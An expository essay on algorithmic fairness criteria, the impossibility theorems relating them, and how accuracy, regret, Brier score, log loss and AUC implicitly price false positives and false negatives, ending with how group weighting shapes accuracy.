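# Fairness and accuracy in predictive modelling: what accuracy measures assume, and what fairness costs

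## Predictions, errors and measures of group fairness

A predictive model uses data about a person to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, reoffending or developing heart disease. Banks use these estimates to help decide whom to lend to, courts whom to detain, insurers whom to charge more and employers whom to hire. They usually want the model to be accurate. The public also wants it not to treat one group of people worse than another, and the law often requires this.

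A common belief is that developers start with an accurate model and make it fairer by giving up some accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes how this belief took hold. Researchers usually set up the problem as maximising accuracy subject to a fairness constraint, which presumes that the two compete. Studies of criminal justice, child welfare, hiring and advertising then found that they did, and many researchers came to assume that they compete nearly everywhere.

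The assumed trade-off between fairness and accuracy also shapes how researchers question the public. In a survey of 777 people in the United States, *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) asked some participants to choose among four versions of an automated system. The version that strongly favoured brunettes (a stand-in for bias) otherwise gave correct results, and the version that favoured nobody gave highly incorrect ones. No version was both fair and correct. Participants nonetheless tended to see unfair outcomes as failures of accuracy, so their idea of accuracy was broader than the wording of the choices allowed.

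Whether fairness reduces accuracy depends on what an accuracy figure measures, what a fairness requirement does to the best accuracy a model can reach, and how large the loss is in practice. None of these questions has a clear answer without exact definitions of "accuracy" and "fairness", and both words have several meanings.

### From features to a decision

A model's inputs are features: a loan applicant's income and credit history, say, or a defendant's age and past convictions. Among all people with exactly the same features, some share will have the outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this share the true risk. Nobody observes it directly, so the model approximates it with a risk score, a number from 0 to 1. (Some tools report the score on another scale, such as 1 to 10.)

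To turn scores into decisions, an agency usually picks a threshold and flags everyone whose score is at or above it. Flagging people means selecting them for an action, which may be a burden, such as detention, or a benefit, such as a place in a support programme. Two agencies that use identical scores but different thresholds can make different decisions about the same person. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

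There are two kinds of error: flagging a person who does not have the outcome, and failing to flag a person who does. The table gives invented counts for two groups of 100 people each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, have the outcome) | 30 | 18 |
| False positives (flagged, do not have it) | 20 | 12 |
| False negatives (not flagged, have it) | 20 | 12 |
| True negatives (not flagged, do not have it) | 30 | 58 |

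All the usual performance measures are ratios of these counts:

- The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome: 50% in group A and 30% in group B.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, which is 60% in A and 76% in B.
- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. It is 60% in both groups. The remaining 40% is the false negative rate (FNR).
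- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, again 60% in both.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags: 20 of 50 in A, or 40%, and 12 of 70 in B, or about 17%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who lack the outcome. That is one minus precision, whereas the usual false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged. On the entry's definition, both groups in the table would score 40%, and the disparity at the centre of the best-known dispute in this field would disappear. Accuracy can also mislead, since it is 16 points higher in group B even though precision and recall are the same in both groups. It is higher because B has more people without the outcome,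 most of whom the model correctly does not flag.

### Four definitions of group fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures, and most are variations on a few ideas. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a person has the outcome, S is the risk score, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the person, and G is the person's group.

**Calibration by group** concerns the score. Among people in any group g who receive the score s, a share s should have the outcome:

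P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and group g.

The moral idea is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a score of 0.7 corresponded to a 70% risk in one group and a 50% risk in another, a decision-maker would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

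Calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse minority applicants and bases its scores only on neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and other applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

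**Demographic parity** concerns decisions, and requires the model to flag each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

This criterion rests on the idea that the groups have an equal claim to whatever is being allocated, regardless of what the data record about them. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) state the criterion as requiring that the people who receive a given classification have the same demographics as the population. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it when flawed or biased measurement makes the recorded outcome untrustworthy.

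Critics of demographic parity object that it ignores the outcome being predicted. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that a lender could satisfy it by approving the same proportion of each group but choosing qualified applicants in one and unqualified applicants in the other. If base rates differ between groups, even a model that predicted every outcome correctly would violate it.

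Hardt and his co-authors proposed two alternatives that do take the outcome into account. **Equal opportunity** requires equal recall:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).

They had in mind decisions where flagging is a benefit and the outcome is a kind of qualification, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. **Equalized odds** adds the same condition for people without the outcome:

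P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires that people with the same outcome face the same risk of a prediction error, whatever their group. If defendants who never reoffend are flagged more often in one group than in another, those in the first group face a higher risk of an error they did nothing to deserve. A perfect predictor always satisfies both of Hardt and colleagues' criteria, equalized odds and equal opportunity.

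In the table, the model satisfies equal opportunity but fails equalized odds. It also fails demographic parity, since it flags 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a model generally cannot satisfy all of these measures at once. Chouldechova proved the same in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), published at about the same time.

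Chouldechova's version needs only the counts in the table. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number with the outcome is pN, and the model flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives the true positives. If precision is PPV, every true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

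This equation follows from the definitions of the measures, so it holds however good or bad the model is, provided the model correctly flags at least one person with the outcome and the group includes someone without it. If precision is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.4 in both groups, a group with a base rate of 50% must have a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%. A group with a base rate of 30% must have a false positive rate of 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17%. Redesigning the model cannot change either false positive rate while precision, the false negative rate and the base rates stay the same.

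One could require equal error rates instead. Suppose the model keeps its recall of 60% in both groups and now flags 40% of the people without the outcome in group B, as it does in A. Then B has 18 true positives and 28 false positives, and its precision drops to 39%, so flagged people in the two groups are no longer equally likely to have the outcome.

This can matter even when the base rates are not far apart. Chouldechova used Florida data from the dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. In those data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and recall were the same for both groups, the identity implies that the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

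Kleinberg and colleagues studied scores before any threshold is applied. They asked for calibration within each group and two "balance" conditions. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same average score among people with the outcome, and also among people without it. They are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores.

The conflict follows from averages. In a calibrated group, the mean score equals the base rate p. If u is the mean score of people with the outcome and v is the mean score of people without it, then p = pu + (1 − p)v, which rearranges to p(1 − u) = (1 − p)v. When two groups have different base rates but the same u and v, this equation can hold in both only if u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. Calibrated scores can therefore have the same u and v in both groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and perfect prediction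 hardly ever occurs in practice. The result applies whether the scores come from software or from human judges who assign risk estimates.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. The share of a group that a model flags is p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If recall and the false positive rate are equal across groups but p is not, the flagged shares can match only if recall equals the false positive rate. The model then flags people with and without the outcome equally often, which makes it useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) states the general result for scores. When base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of calibration, equalized odds and demographic parity, with the last two applied to the whole distribution of scores. The paper also notes that researchers on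 educational and employment tests had already found in the 1960s and 1970s that their definitions of a fair test could not all hold together.

### How strict the conflict is

The theorems are about exact equality, which few practitioners need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences between groups and looked for models that came close to equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates together. In both their analysis and experiments on five real datasets, they found large sets of such models, even with moderate gaps in base rates. A tight limit on how many people could be selected tended to help.

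The identity shows that a tolerance for small differences can remove the problem for one pair of groups and leave most of it in place for another. Suppose group A keeps the figures in the table, and group B has a base rate of 45%, precision of 57% and a false negative rate of 37%. B's false positive rate is then about 39%, against 40% in A, and no measure differs by more than three points. If B's base rate were 30%, allowing differences of five points in both precision and the false negative rate would only bring its false positive rate up to 23%.

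*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) adds a second qualification. The theorems apply two criteria to the same output, either the score or the decision, but a developer can instead require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decision. For example, a better model than the one in the table might have recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Among the people it flags, 80% in group A and 63% in group B have the outcome; among those it does not flag, 20% and 10% do. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and decision, the scores are calibrated by group, and a common threshold of 0.5 reproduces the decisions, with equal error rates.

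This does not always work. With recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% in both groups, unflagged people in A would need a score of 0.40 and flagged people in B a score of 0.39, so any single threshold that flags the people in B would also flag those in A. Reich and Vijaykumar show more generally that better features make the combination easier to achieve. Even then, precision differs between the groups (80% against 63% in the earlier example), so a conflict remains between a different pair of criteria.

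### What the theorems leave open

These results show that fairness criteria can conflict with one another. Neither theorem compares a fair model with a more accurate unfair one, so neither proves that fairness conflicts with accuracy, though they are often read that way. Even the abstract of Bell and colleagues' paper describes the theorem as forcing "trade-offs between common notions of fairness and performance". The confusion is understandable because precision and error rates are performance measures that become fairness criteria when they are required to be equal across groups.

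The two models above make the difference concrete. Replacing the model in the table with the better one raises overall accuracy from 68% to 80% and closes the gap in false positive rates. Nobody paid for equalized odds with accuracy here. The price was equal precision, which the first model had and the second does not. Greater accuracy can even ease the conflict, since at the limit of perfect prediction calibration and equalized odds hold together. (Demographic parity is the exception: with unequal base rates it rules out the perfect predictor, so there the clash with accuracy is direct.)

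Another mistake is to treat a conflict between formulas as a conflict between values. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), many philosophical and policy discussions assume that the first implies the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ben Green and Lily Hu's objection that treating incompatible statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The objection seems right but limited. The theorems are no problem for someone who thinks only calibration matters morally, but they are a real one for anyone who thinks equal error rates matter too.

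*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) examines whether fairness reduces accuracy by comparing the best decision rule available with no fairness requirement to the best rule that satisfies a chosen fairness criterion. How much worse the second rule performs depends on the criterion, the population and the definition of "best", which the theorems did not need to specify.

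## How an accuracy measure sets the price of each error

Calling one decision rule better than another requires a view of how bad each kind of error is. Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, so wrongly detaining a defendant lowers it by exactly as much as wrongly releasing one. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object that most legal and ethical frameworks reject this equal weighting. They use a simple cost model to show what accuracy and each of its common alternatives assume about how bad each error is.

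### Error price and regret

Suppose we weight one false positive and one false negative by how bad each is, and the two weights add up to 1. The error price, c, is the weight of the false positive, so the weight of the false negative is 1 − c. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, c is 0.2. More generally, a false negative is (1 − c)/c times as bad as a false positive.

Regret is the average cost of a model's errors per person. With FP false positives and FN false negatives among N people,

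R(c) = [c × FP + (1 − c) × FN] / N.

A perfect predictor has a regret of zero at every price.

The weights given to the two errors also determine where to put the threshold. Suppose a false alarm has weight c and a miss has weight 1 − c, and take a person whose calibrated risk score is s. Flagging this person is a mistake with probability 1 − s, so the expected loss is c(1 − s). Not flagging is a mistake with probability s, so the expected loss is (1 − c)s. Flagging has the lower expected loss when c(1 − s) < (1 − c)s, which simplifies to s > c, so the best threshold for a calibrated score is c. An agency that considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore flag everyone with a risk of 20% or more. An agency that flags people at 50% acts as if the two errors were equally bad, even if it has never discussed how they compare.

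This rule assumes that scores are calibrated. If people who score 0.2 actually have a 10% risk, a threshold of 0.2 is too low for an agency that wants to act only when the risk is at least 20%. Flores and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that finding the best threshold for a miscalibrated score amounts to recalibrating it.

Accuracy is the special case c = ½. At that price, regret is half of (FP + FN)/N, and (FP + FN)/N is the share of cases that the model gets wrong. So

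accuracy = 1 − 2R(½).

Ranking models by accuracy amounts to ranking them by the harm their errors cause, assuming that false negatives and false positives are equally harmful. Flores and colleagues apply this to prostate cancer screening, where a false negative may lead to death and a false positive to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. A patient whose cancer is missed avoids the harm of treatment, so the net harm of a false negative is the harm of death minus the harm of erectile dysfunction. The two errors are therefore equally harmful only if erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death.

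### A worked example

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people have the outcome. Model A flags 40 people, 30 of them correctly. Model B flags 200 people, 80 of them correctly. The table compares the two models with flagging nobody and flagging everybody.

| Rule | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | Regret at c = 0.5 | Regret at c = 0.1 | Regret at c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 | 92% | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
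| Model B | 80 | 120 | 86% | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| Flag everybody | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.450 | 0.090 | 0.018 |

Model B finds 80 of the 100 people with the outcome, but its accuracy is lower than that of flagging nobody. Whether B is worse than A depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. With a weight of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, A's errors have a weighted total of 10c + 70(1 − c) and B's have 120c + 20(1 − c). B's total is lower when 50(1 − c) is greater than 110c, meaning that a miss is more than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, or c is below about 0.31.

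The threshold rule explains this number. Suppose A and B use the same risk score, but A has a higher threshold. B then flags 160 people whom A does not, and 50 of them, or 31%, have the outcome. Flagging these extra people is worthwhile only if the error price is below 0.31.

The best rule in the table depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a false alarm is more than three times as bad as a miss, flagging nobody does the least harm. If a miss is more than 39 times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should flag everybody, which it can do without a model. Between those limits, A is best when a miss is up to 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and B is best above that. The accuracy column describes only the case where the two errors are equally bad.

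### What other measures assume about the price

Medical researchers often use net benefit, which makes the user state a price. It is the number of true positives per person, minus a deduction for false positives:

net benefit = TP/N − [c/(1 − c)] × FP/N.

At a price of 0.1, each false positive subtracts one ninth of a true positive from the net benefit. Model B then has a net benefit of about 67 per 1,000 people, equivalent to 67 true positives with no false positives, and model A has about 29. Since net benefit equals the base rate minus R(c)/(1 − c), it ranks models in the same order as regret at any one price. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of prices.

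Precision at top k suits programmes with a fixed number of places. If a programme must flag exactly K people and P people have the outcome, the total cost of its errors is

c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP.

The value of c affects only the first two terms, which are the same for every model, so the best model is always the one that finds the most true positives and therefore has the highest precision. But whoever chose K may have made a judgement about c. If the last people to get a place have a risk below c, the programme would do better to leave some places empty. Flores and colleagues therefore restrict such measures to cases where more than K people would benefit from being flagged.

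Other measures average regret over many prices, which makes sense when the people who will use a score disagree about costs or have not yet decided on them. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the risk score and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. It weights every price from 0 to 1 equally. To see why, imagine one user for each possible price, each of whom uses that price as the threshold. For a person who has the outcome and a score of s, every user with a price above s makes a false negative costing 1 − c. Adding up these costs for prices from s to 1 gives (1 − s)²/2. For a person without the outcome, every user with a price below s makes a false positive costing c, and these costs add up to s²/2. Both are half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average regret. (The theorem in Flores and colleagues' paper leaves out the factor of two, but their proof contains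 it. It makes no difference to which model wins.)

Log loss is the average of −log(s) for people with the outcome and −log(1 − s) for people without it. It also averages regret, but weights each price c by 1/[c(1 − c)], so a price of 0.01 gets about 25 times the weight of a price of 0.5. The range in which a miss is 10 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm gets the same total weight as the range from 1 to 2 times. This weighting makes log loss sensitive to confident mistakes, and it becomes infinite if even one person with a score of zero has the outcome.

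The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. No price appears in this definition, but the statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that one is present. If the scores are calibrated and the base rate is p, then

AUC = 1 − (average regret) / [2p(1 − p)],

where the average runs over the model's own scores, each used in turn as the price. A model that gives most patients scores near 0.05 is judged mainly at prices near 0.05, and a model with more scores near 0.5 is judged more at those. Two models tested on the same patients can thus face different assumptions about how bad a missed cancer is. Hand objected that this lets the model determine the relative importance of the errors, although its developers trained it only to predict outcomes.

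Calibrated scores average out at the base rate, so the average weight that AUC puts on a false alarm is also the base rate. If 10% of people have a disease, a false alarm gets an average weight of 0.1 and a miss gets 0.9, which makes a miss nine times as bad. The rarity of the disease is no reason to think this ratio is right.

Hand's criticism of AUC is strongest when each decision is made independently of the others. When places are limited and their number varies from site to site, ranking is what matters, and Flores and colleagues themselves recommend AUC. AUC also made sense when machine-learning researchers adopted it, because many popular methods then produced badly calibrated scores and AUC allowed researchers to compare rankings alone.

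### Averaging over implausible prices

The Brier score gives equal weight to every possible trade-off between false positives and false negatives, including trade-offs that no one would make. In a 2017 critique of the score's use in medicine, Assel and colleagues objected that doctors deciding on a biopsy, for example, would consider only a narrow range of risk thresholds. They compared the Brier score with net benefit at thresholds such as 5%, 10% and 20%, and concluded that net benefit better reflects what matters in the clinic.

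Flores and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million simulated patients. The table shows some of their results. Lower Brier scores and higher net benefit are better.

| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Bounded Brier score, 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Well calibrated | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
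| Assume everyone is positive | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Assume everyone is negative | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Assuming that nobody has the disease does much better on the ordinary Brier score than using the highly sensitive test. At a threshold of 5%, however, the sensitive test has the highest net benefit, and assuming that nobody has the disease has a net benefit of zero. Assel and colleagues were right about this, and Flores and colleagues do not dispute it. Flores and colleagues still average over different relative weights for false positives and false negatives, but they leave out the implausible ones.

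The bounded Brier score in the last column does this. If every plausible decision threshold lies between 5% and 20%, scores of 30% and 90% lead to the same decision, so the difference between them should not count. The calculation therefore raises every score below 5% to 5% and lowers every score above 20% to 20%. It then takes the mean squared error, subtracts the error that perfect predictions would have after the same adjustment, and divides by the width of the range. The result is twice the average regret over the plausible thresholds. Log loss has a similar bounded version. In the simulation, the bounded Brier score ranked the tests almost exactly as net benefit at 5% did. The exception was the strategy of treating everyone as positive, which does well at a threshold of 5% and badly at 20%.

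The choice of threshold range can also reverse a ranking on real data. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer, but guidelines and researchers have put the risk threshold for offering it at 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on a single dataset from a US breast-screening consortium. One model, which they had adjusted during training for a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others). Over the range from 1.66% to 3%, however, its bounded score was about 18% better than those of the other three, which tied.

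There is still disagreement about whether to average across thresholds at all. A decision curve shows where two models cross, which an average can hide. But someone choosing one model for doctors with different thresholds may want a single figure. Flores and colleagues argue that averaging net benefit directly gives a result that is hard to interpret. Net benefit is measured in true positives, and the value of a true positive depends on how much the patient minds the treatment, so patients who differ on that are in effect using different units. Regret instead holds the harm of untreated disease fixed and lets the burden of treatment vary. This helps only if patients agree about the harm of untreated disease, which the paper acknowledges as an assumption. Someone must also choose the range of thresholds, and weighting all thresholds within it equally is another judgement, though a smaller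 one than weighting all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally.

### Which measures researchers report

To find out which measures researchers use, Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, on machine learning in general; FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency; and CHIL, on health. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each paper, decide whether it involved a binary classifier and list the measures it reported. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then checked the papers Haiku had identified, and the team checked a few by hand.

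Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML (55.8% of relevant papers) and FAccT (61.3%). At CHIL, AUC was the most common (78.8%), and 33.6% of papers reported accuracy. The area under the precision-recall curve, another ranking measure, appeared in 27.7% of papers at CHIL but only 8.7% at ICML and 2.9% at FAccT. Fewer than 15% of papers used Brier scores, log loss or similar measures for evaluation.

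The hand checks found the counts for accuracy and AUC reliable, though the paper gives no error rate for them. Its further conclusion, that most researchers use measures unsuited to their setting, has weaker support because it requires knowing whether the decisions in each paper are independent or compete for limited places. Sonnet's answers suggested that nearly all were independent, but the researchers left these answers out of their summary because the question called for more complex reasoning. Some papers may also involve no real decision and report accuracy so that others can compare results. It is still striking that most papers on binary classifiers at FAccT, a conference devoted to fairness, reported a measure that treats all errors as equally bad. The weight given to each error also affects how much a fairness requirement appears to reduce performance.

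### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science argued about how to weigh errors long before machine learning. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the fact that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this judgment depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, adapts his example, saying that engineers should demand more confidence that a seat-belt buckle works than that a trouser-belt buckle does. Rudner's claim is essentially an informal version of the threshold rule, which accepts a hypothesis if its probability is at least c, where c depends on how serious the errors would be.

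Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas developed the idea in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in animals. Toxicologists must choose a level of statistical significance. A lenient level produces more false positives, which lead to needless regulation and costs for industry. A strict level produces more false negatives, which endanger public health. Douglas concluded that scientists should weigh these consequences when they choose the level.

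Johnson extends the argument to machine learning. A system that recognises human shapes with 75% accuracy may be good enough to switch on office lights, but not to stop a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. She finds the same reasoning on both sides of the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Critics who want equal false positive rates argue that wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous does especially serious harm. Defenders argue that judges without the tool would make worse mistakes.

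Biddle (2022) identifies six stages at which developers of tools for predicting reoffending make value judgements, from framing the problem and choosing data to deciding how much to disclose once the tool is in use. According to Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, Karaca (2021) locates social values mainly in the error costs that developers set for training. Different costs can produce different models from the same data. Karaca treats training with equal costs as simply a way to maximise predictive accuracy. Sterkenburg replies that the evidence does not force developers to choose equal costs either. The accuracy identity supports him, because maximising accuracy still assigns a cost to each error, the same one for all.

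### Can modellers leave the prices to others?

Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. His example was a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey can rely on the same probability and reach different decisions.

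The same division of labour seems natural for risk scores. Johnson notes that, according to the COMPAS manual, the score is one input to an assessment, and practitioners interpret it and decide on the plan. A court could use the score to decide on bail or to choose who gets help to avoid reoffending, and a false positive is much less harmful in the second case. The threshold rule supports Jeffrey here. If a score is calibrated, each agency can set its own threshold based on how harmful it considers a false positive relative to a false negative, and the developer needs no opinion on that.

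Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. Sterkenburg points out that Jeffrey himself was less confident, and wrote that the view of scientists as suppliers of probabilities faced great difficulties.

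Developers of predictive models face a more practical problem, which is choosing a score to publish. A developer who knew everyone's true risk could ignore prices, because the true risk gives the lowest expected regret at every price. Real scores only approximate the true risk, and one may be better at low prices while another is better at high prices. In the breast cancer data, a developer with no view about prices would have rejected the adjusted model, even though it was the best one at the thresholds doctors use. Jeffrey's reply therefore works fully only when one available score is at least as good as the others at every plausible price. Otherwise the developer needs at least a rough range of prices.

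Johnson adds that many systems sort people into classes or trigger decisions automatically instead of only reporting probabilities, so somebody has already set a threshold. She also cites evidence that risk scores influence judges' rulings, even though a person makes the final decision. Both points limit how many existing systems Jeffrey's view describes, though neither refutes it as an account of what modellers could do.

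Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) raise a broader objection in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They argue that inductive risk shows only that scientific knowledge is fallible, which everyone accepts, not that social values should determine how much evidence is enough. A significance test helps scientists decide whether an effect is present in their data, but accepting a theory takes further evidence from different methods. Bringing in social values would make agreement harder, since people disagree about those values and have no shared way to resolve their disagreements.

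This may well be right about theories, where scientists can suspend judgement and collect more data. A court that must decide on bail today cannot wait, and it risks an error whether it detains or releases the defendant. Uygun Tunç and Tunç also separate scientific judgements from practical decisions, and flagging a person is a practical decision. Their objection therefore largely leaves standing the case for stating explicitly how much weight each error gets.

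Sterkenburg's complaint that some of these arguments are "too quick" concerns another of Johnson's arguments, that any set of data fits many possible models, so developers need further principles, such as a preference for simplicity, to choose among them. She holds that nobody can cleanly separate these scientific principles from social ones. Sterkenburg responds that developers often have reasons that concern only accuracy. For example, learning theorists have proved that an algorithm choosing from a sufficiently restricted class of models will probably come close to the best model in that class, given enough data. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues restricted a network for reading handwritten digits by building in knowledge about images, such as that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere.

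Sterkenburg nonetheless agrees that other considerations are unavoidable. LeCun's team, for example, trained the network to minimise squared error because their training method could not directly minimise the number of misread digits. Sterkenburg does not examine inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally regard as the strongest argument of this kind. For most of his analysis, he treats the choice of how to measure error as part of stating the problem, which comes before learning from data, although he doubts that developers can keep the two apart in practice. The choice of how much weight to give each kind of error fits that description well. More data can improve an estimate of whether a borrower will default, but it cannot determine how many good customers the bank should be willing to turn away to avoid one bad loan.

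## Whose errors the average counts

An accuracy figure also depends on how many people from each group are in the data used to test the model. If w_g is group g's share of the test data and A_g is the model's accuracy within that group, then

accuracy = Σ w_g × A_g, with the shares w_g adding up to 1.

Regret breaks down in the same way, so agreeing on an error price does not settle how much each group counts.

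Suppose model A is right for 95% of a majority group and 65% of a minority group, and model B is right for 92% and 85%. The table shows how they compare under different group weights.

| | Majority | Minority | Weights 90/10 | Weights 60/40 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 65% | 92.0% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| Model B | 92% | 85% | 91.3% | 89.2% | 88.5% |

Model A is 3 points more accurate than model B for the majority and 20 points less accurate for the minority. If the majority's share of the test data is w, A has the higher overall accuracy only when 3w > 20(1 − w), so w must exceed 20/23, or about 87%. A developer who chooses by overall accuracy will therefore pick A if the test data are 90% majority and B if they are 80% majority.

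Often nobody chose these shares. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which patients are grouped by which combination of tests they had. Each group's share reflects how often doctors ordered that combination when the data were collected, and may change as clinical practice changes.

Group shares also affect which model developers end up with. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of prediction error, over the training data. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) point out in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* that this weights each group's loss by its share of those data. If a feature is a good guide to the outcome in the majority but a misleading one in the minority, relying on it lowers the average loss more when the majority is larger. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust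 Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training data. An ordinary model tested on equal numbers from all four groups was about 66% accurate on average, but only about 31% accurate for the worst group.

### Alternatives to the plain average

An agency that knows whom it will serve can weight each group by its share of that population instead of its share of the test set. A hospital whose patients are 60% majority and 40% minority would give each minority case in a 90/10 test set a weight of 4 and each majority case a weight of 2/3. Model B then scores about six points higher. This assumes the condition stated in *ProME* (2026), that group proportions change while the distribution within each group stays fixed. If the hospital's minority patients are older or sicker than those in the test data, the 65% and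 85% may not apply to them.

Reweighting also magnifies chance errors. A test set of 1,000 people with a 90/10 split has only 100 minority members, so model A's 65% has a standard error of nearly five points. Evaluators can reduce this error by testing more minority members, then give the group whatever weight seems right. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) makes the same distinction between sample size and weight for training data, where developers can oversample a group without treating its errors as more important.

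Equal group weights suit someone who thinks each group matters equally, whatever its size. With a 90/10 split, an error about a minority member counts nine times as much as one about a majority member. These weights depend on how the groups are defined, so splitting the minority into two groups would raise its combined weight from a half to two-thirds.

A third approach looks only at the group for which the model performs worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, chooses the model f that solves

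min over f of max over λ of Σ λ_g × L_g(f),

where L_g is the model's average loss in group g and the weights λ_g add up to 1. For any given model, the most damaging choice of weights puts everything on the group with the highest loss, so the method minimises that group's loss. This makes sense if the future mix of groups could be anything at all. It also makes sense to someone who gives moral priority to the worst-off group, however small it is.

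*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) applies the same idea to error rates and compares it with requiring equal error rates. Suppose the best model with equal error rates has an error rate of 20% in every group. The minimax model's highest group error rate cannot exceed 20%, so no group does worse under minimax, and some may do better. Requiring equal error rates can force developers to raise one group's error rate without helping any other group. With more than two groups, several models may have the same highest error rate but differ greatly in the other groups' rates. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the second-highest error rate, then the third, and so on.

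Worst-group objectives can work badly when a group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict. Such a group may have the highest loss under every model, and Group DRO will then favour small gains for it over large gains for everyone else. One response is minimax regret, which compares each group's loss with the lowest loss that any available model could achieve for that group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) instead proposes starting from a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and measuring what fraction of the possible improvement each group receives. The preferred model is the one that makes the smallest fraction as large as possible.

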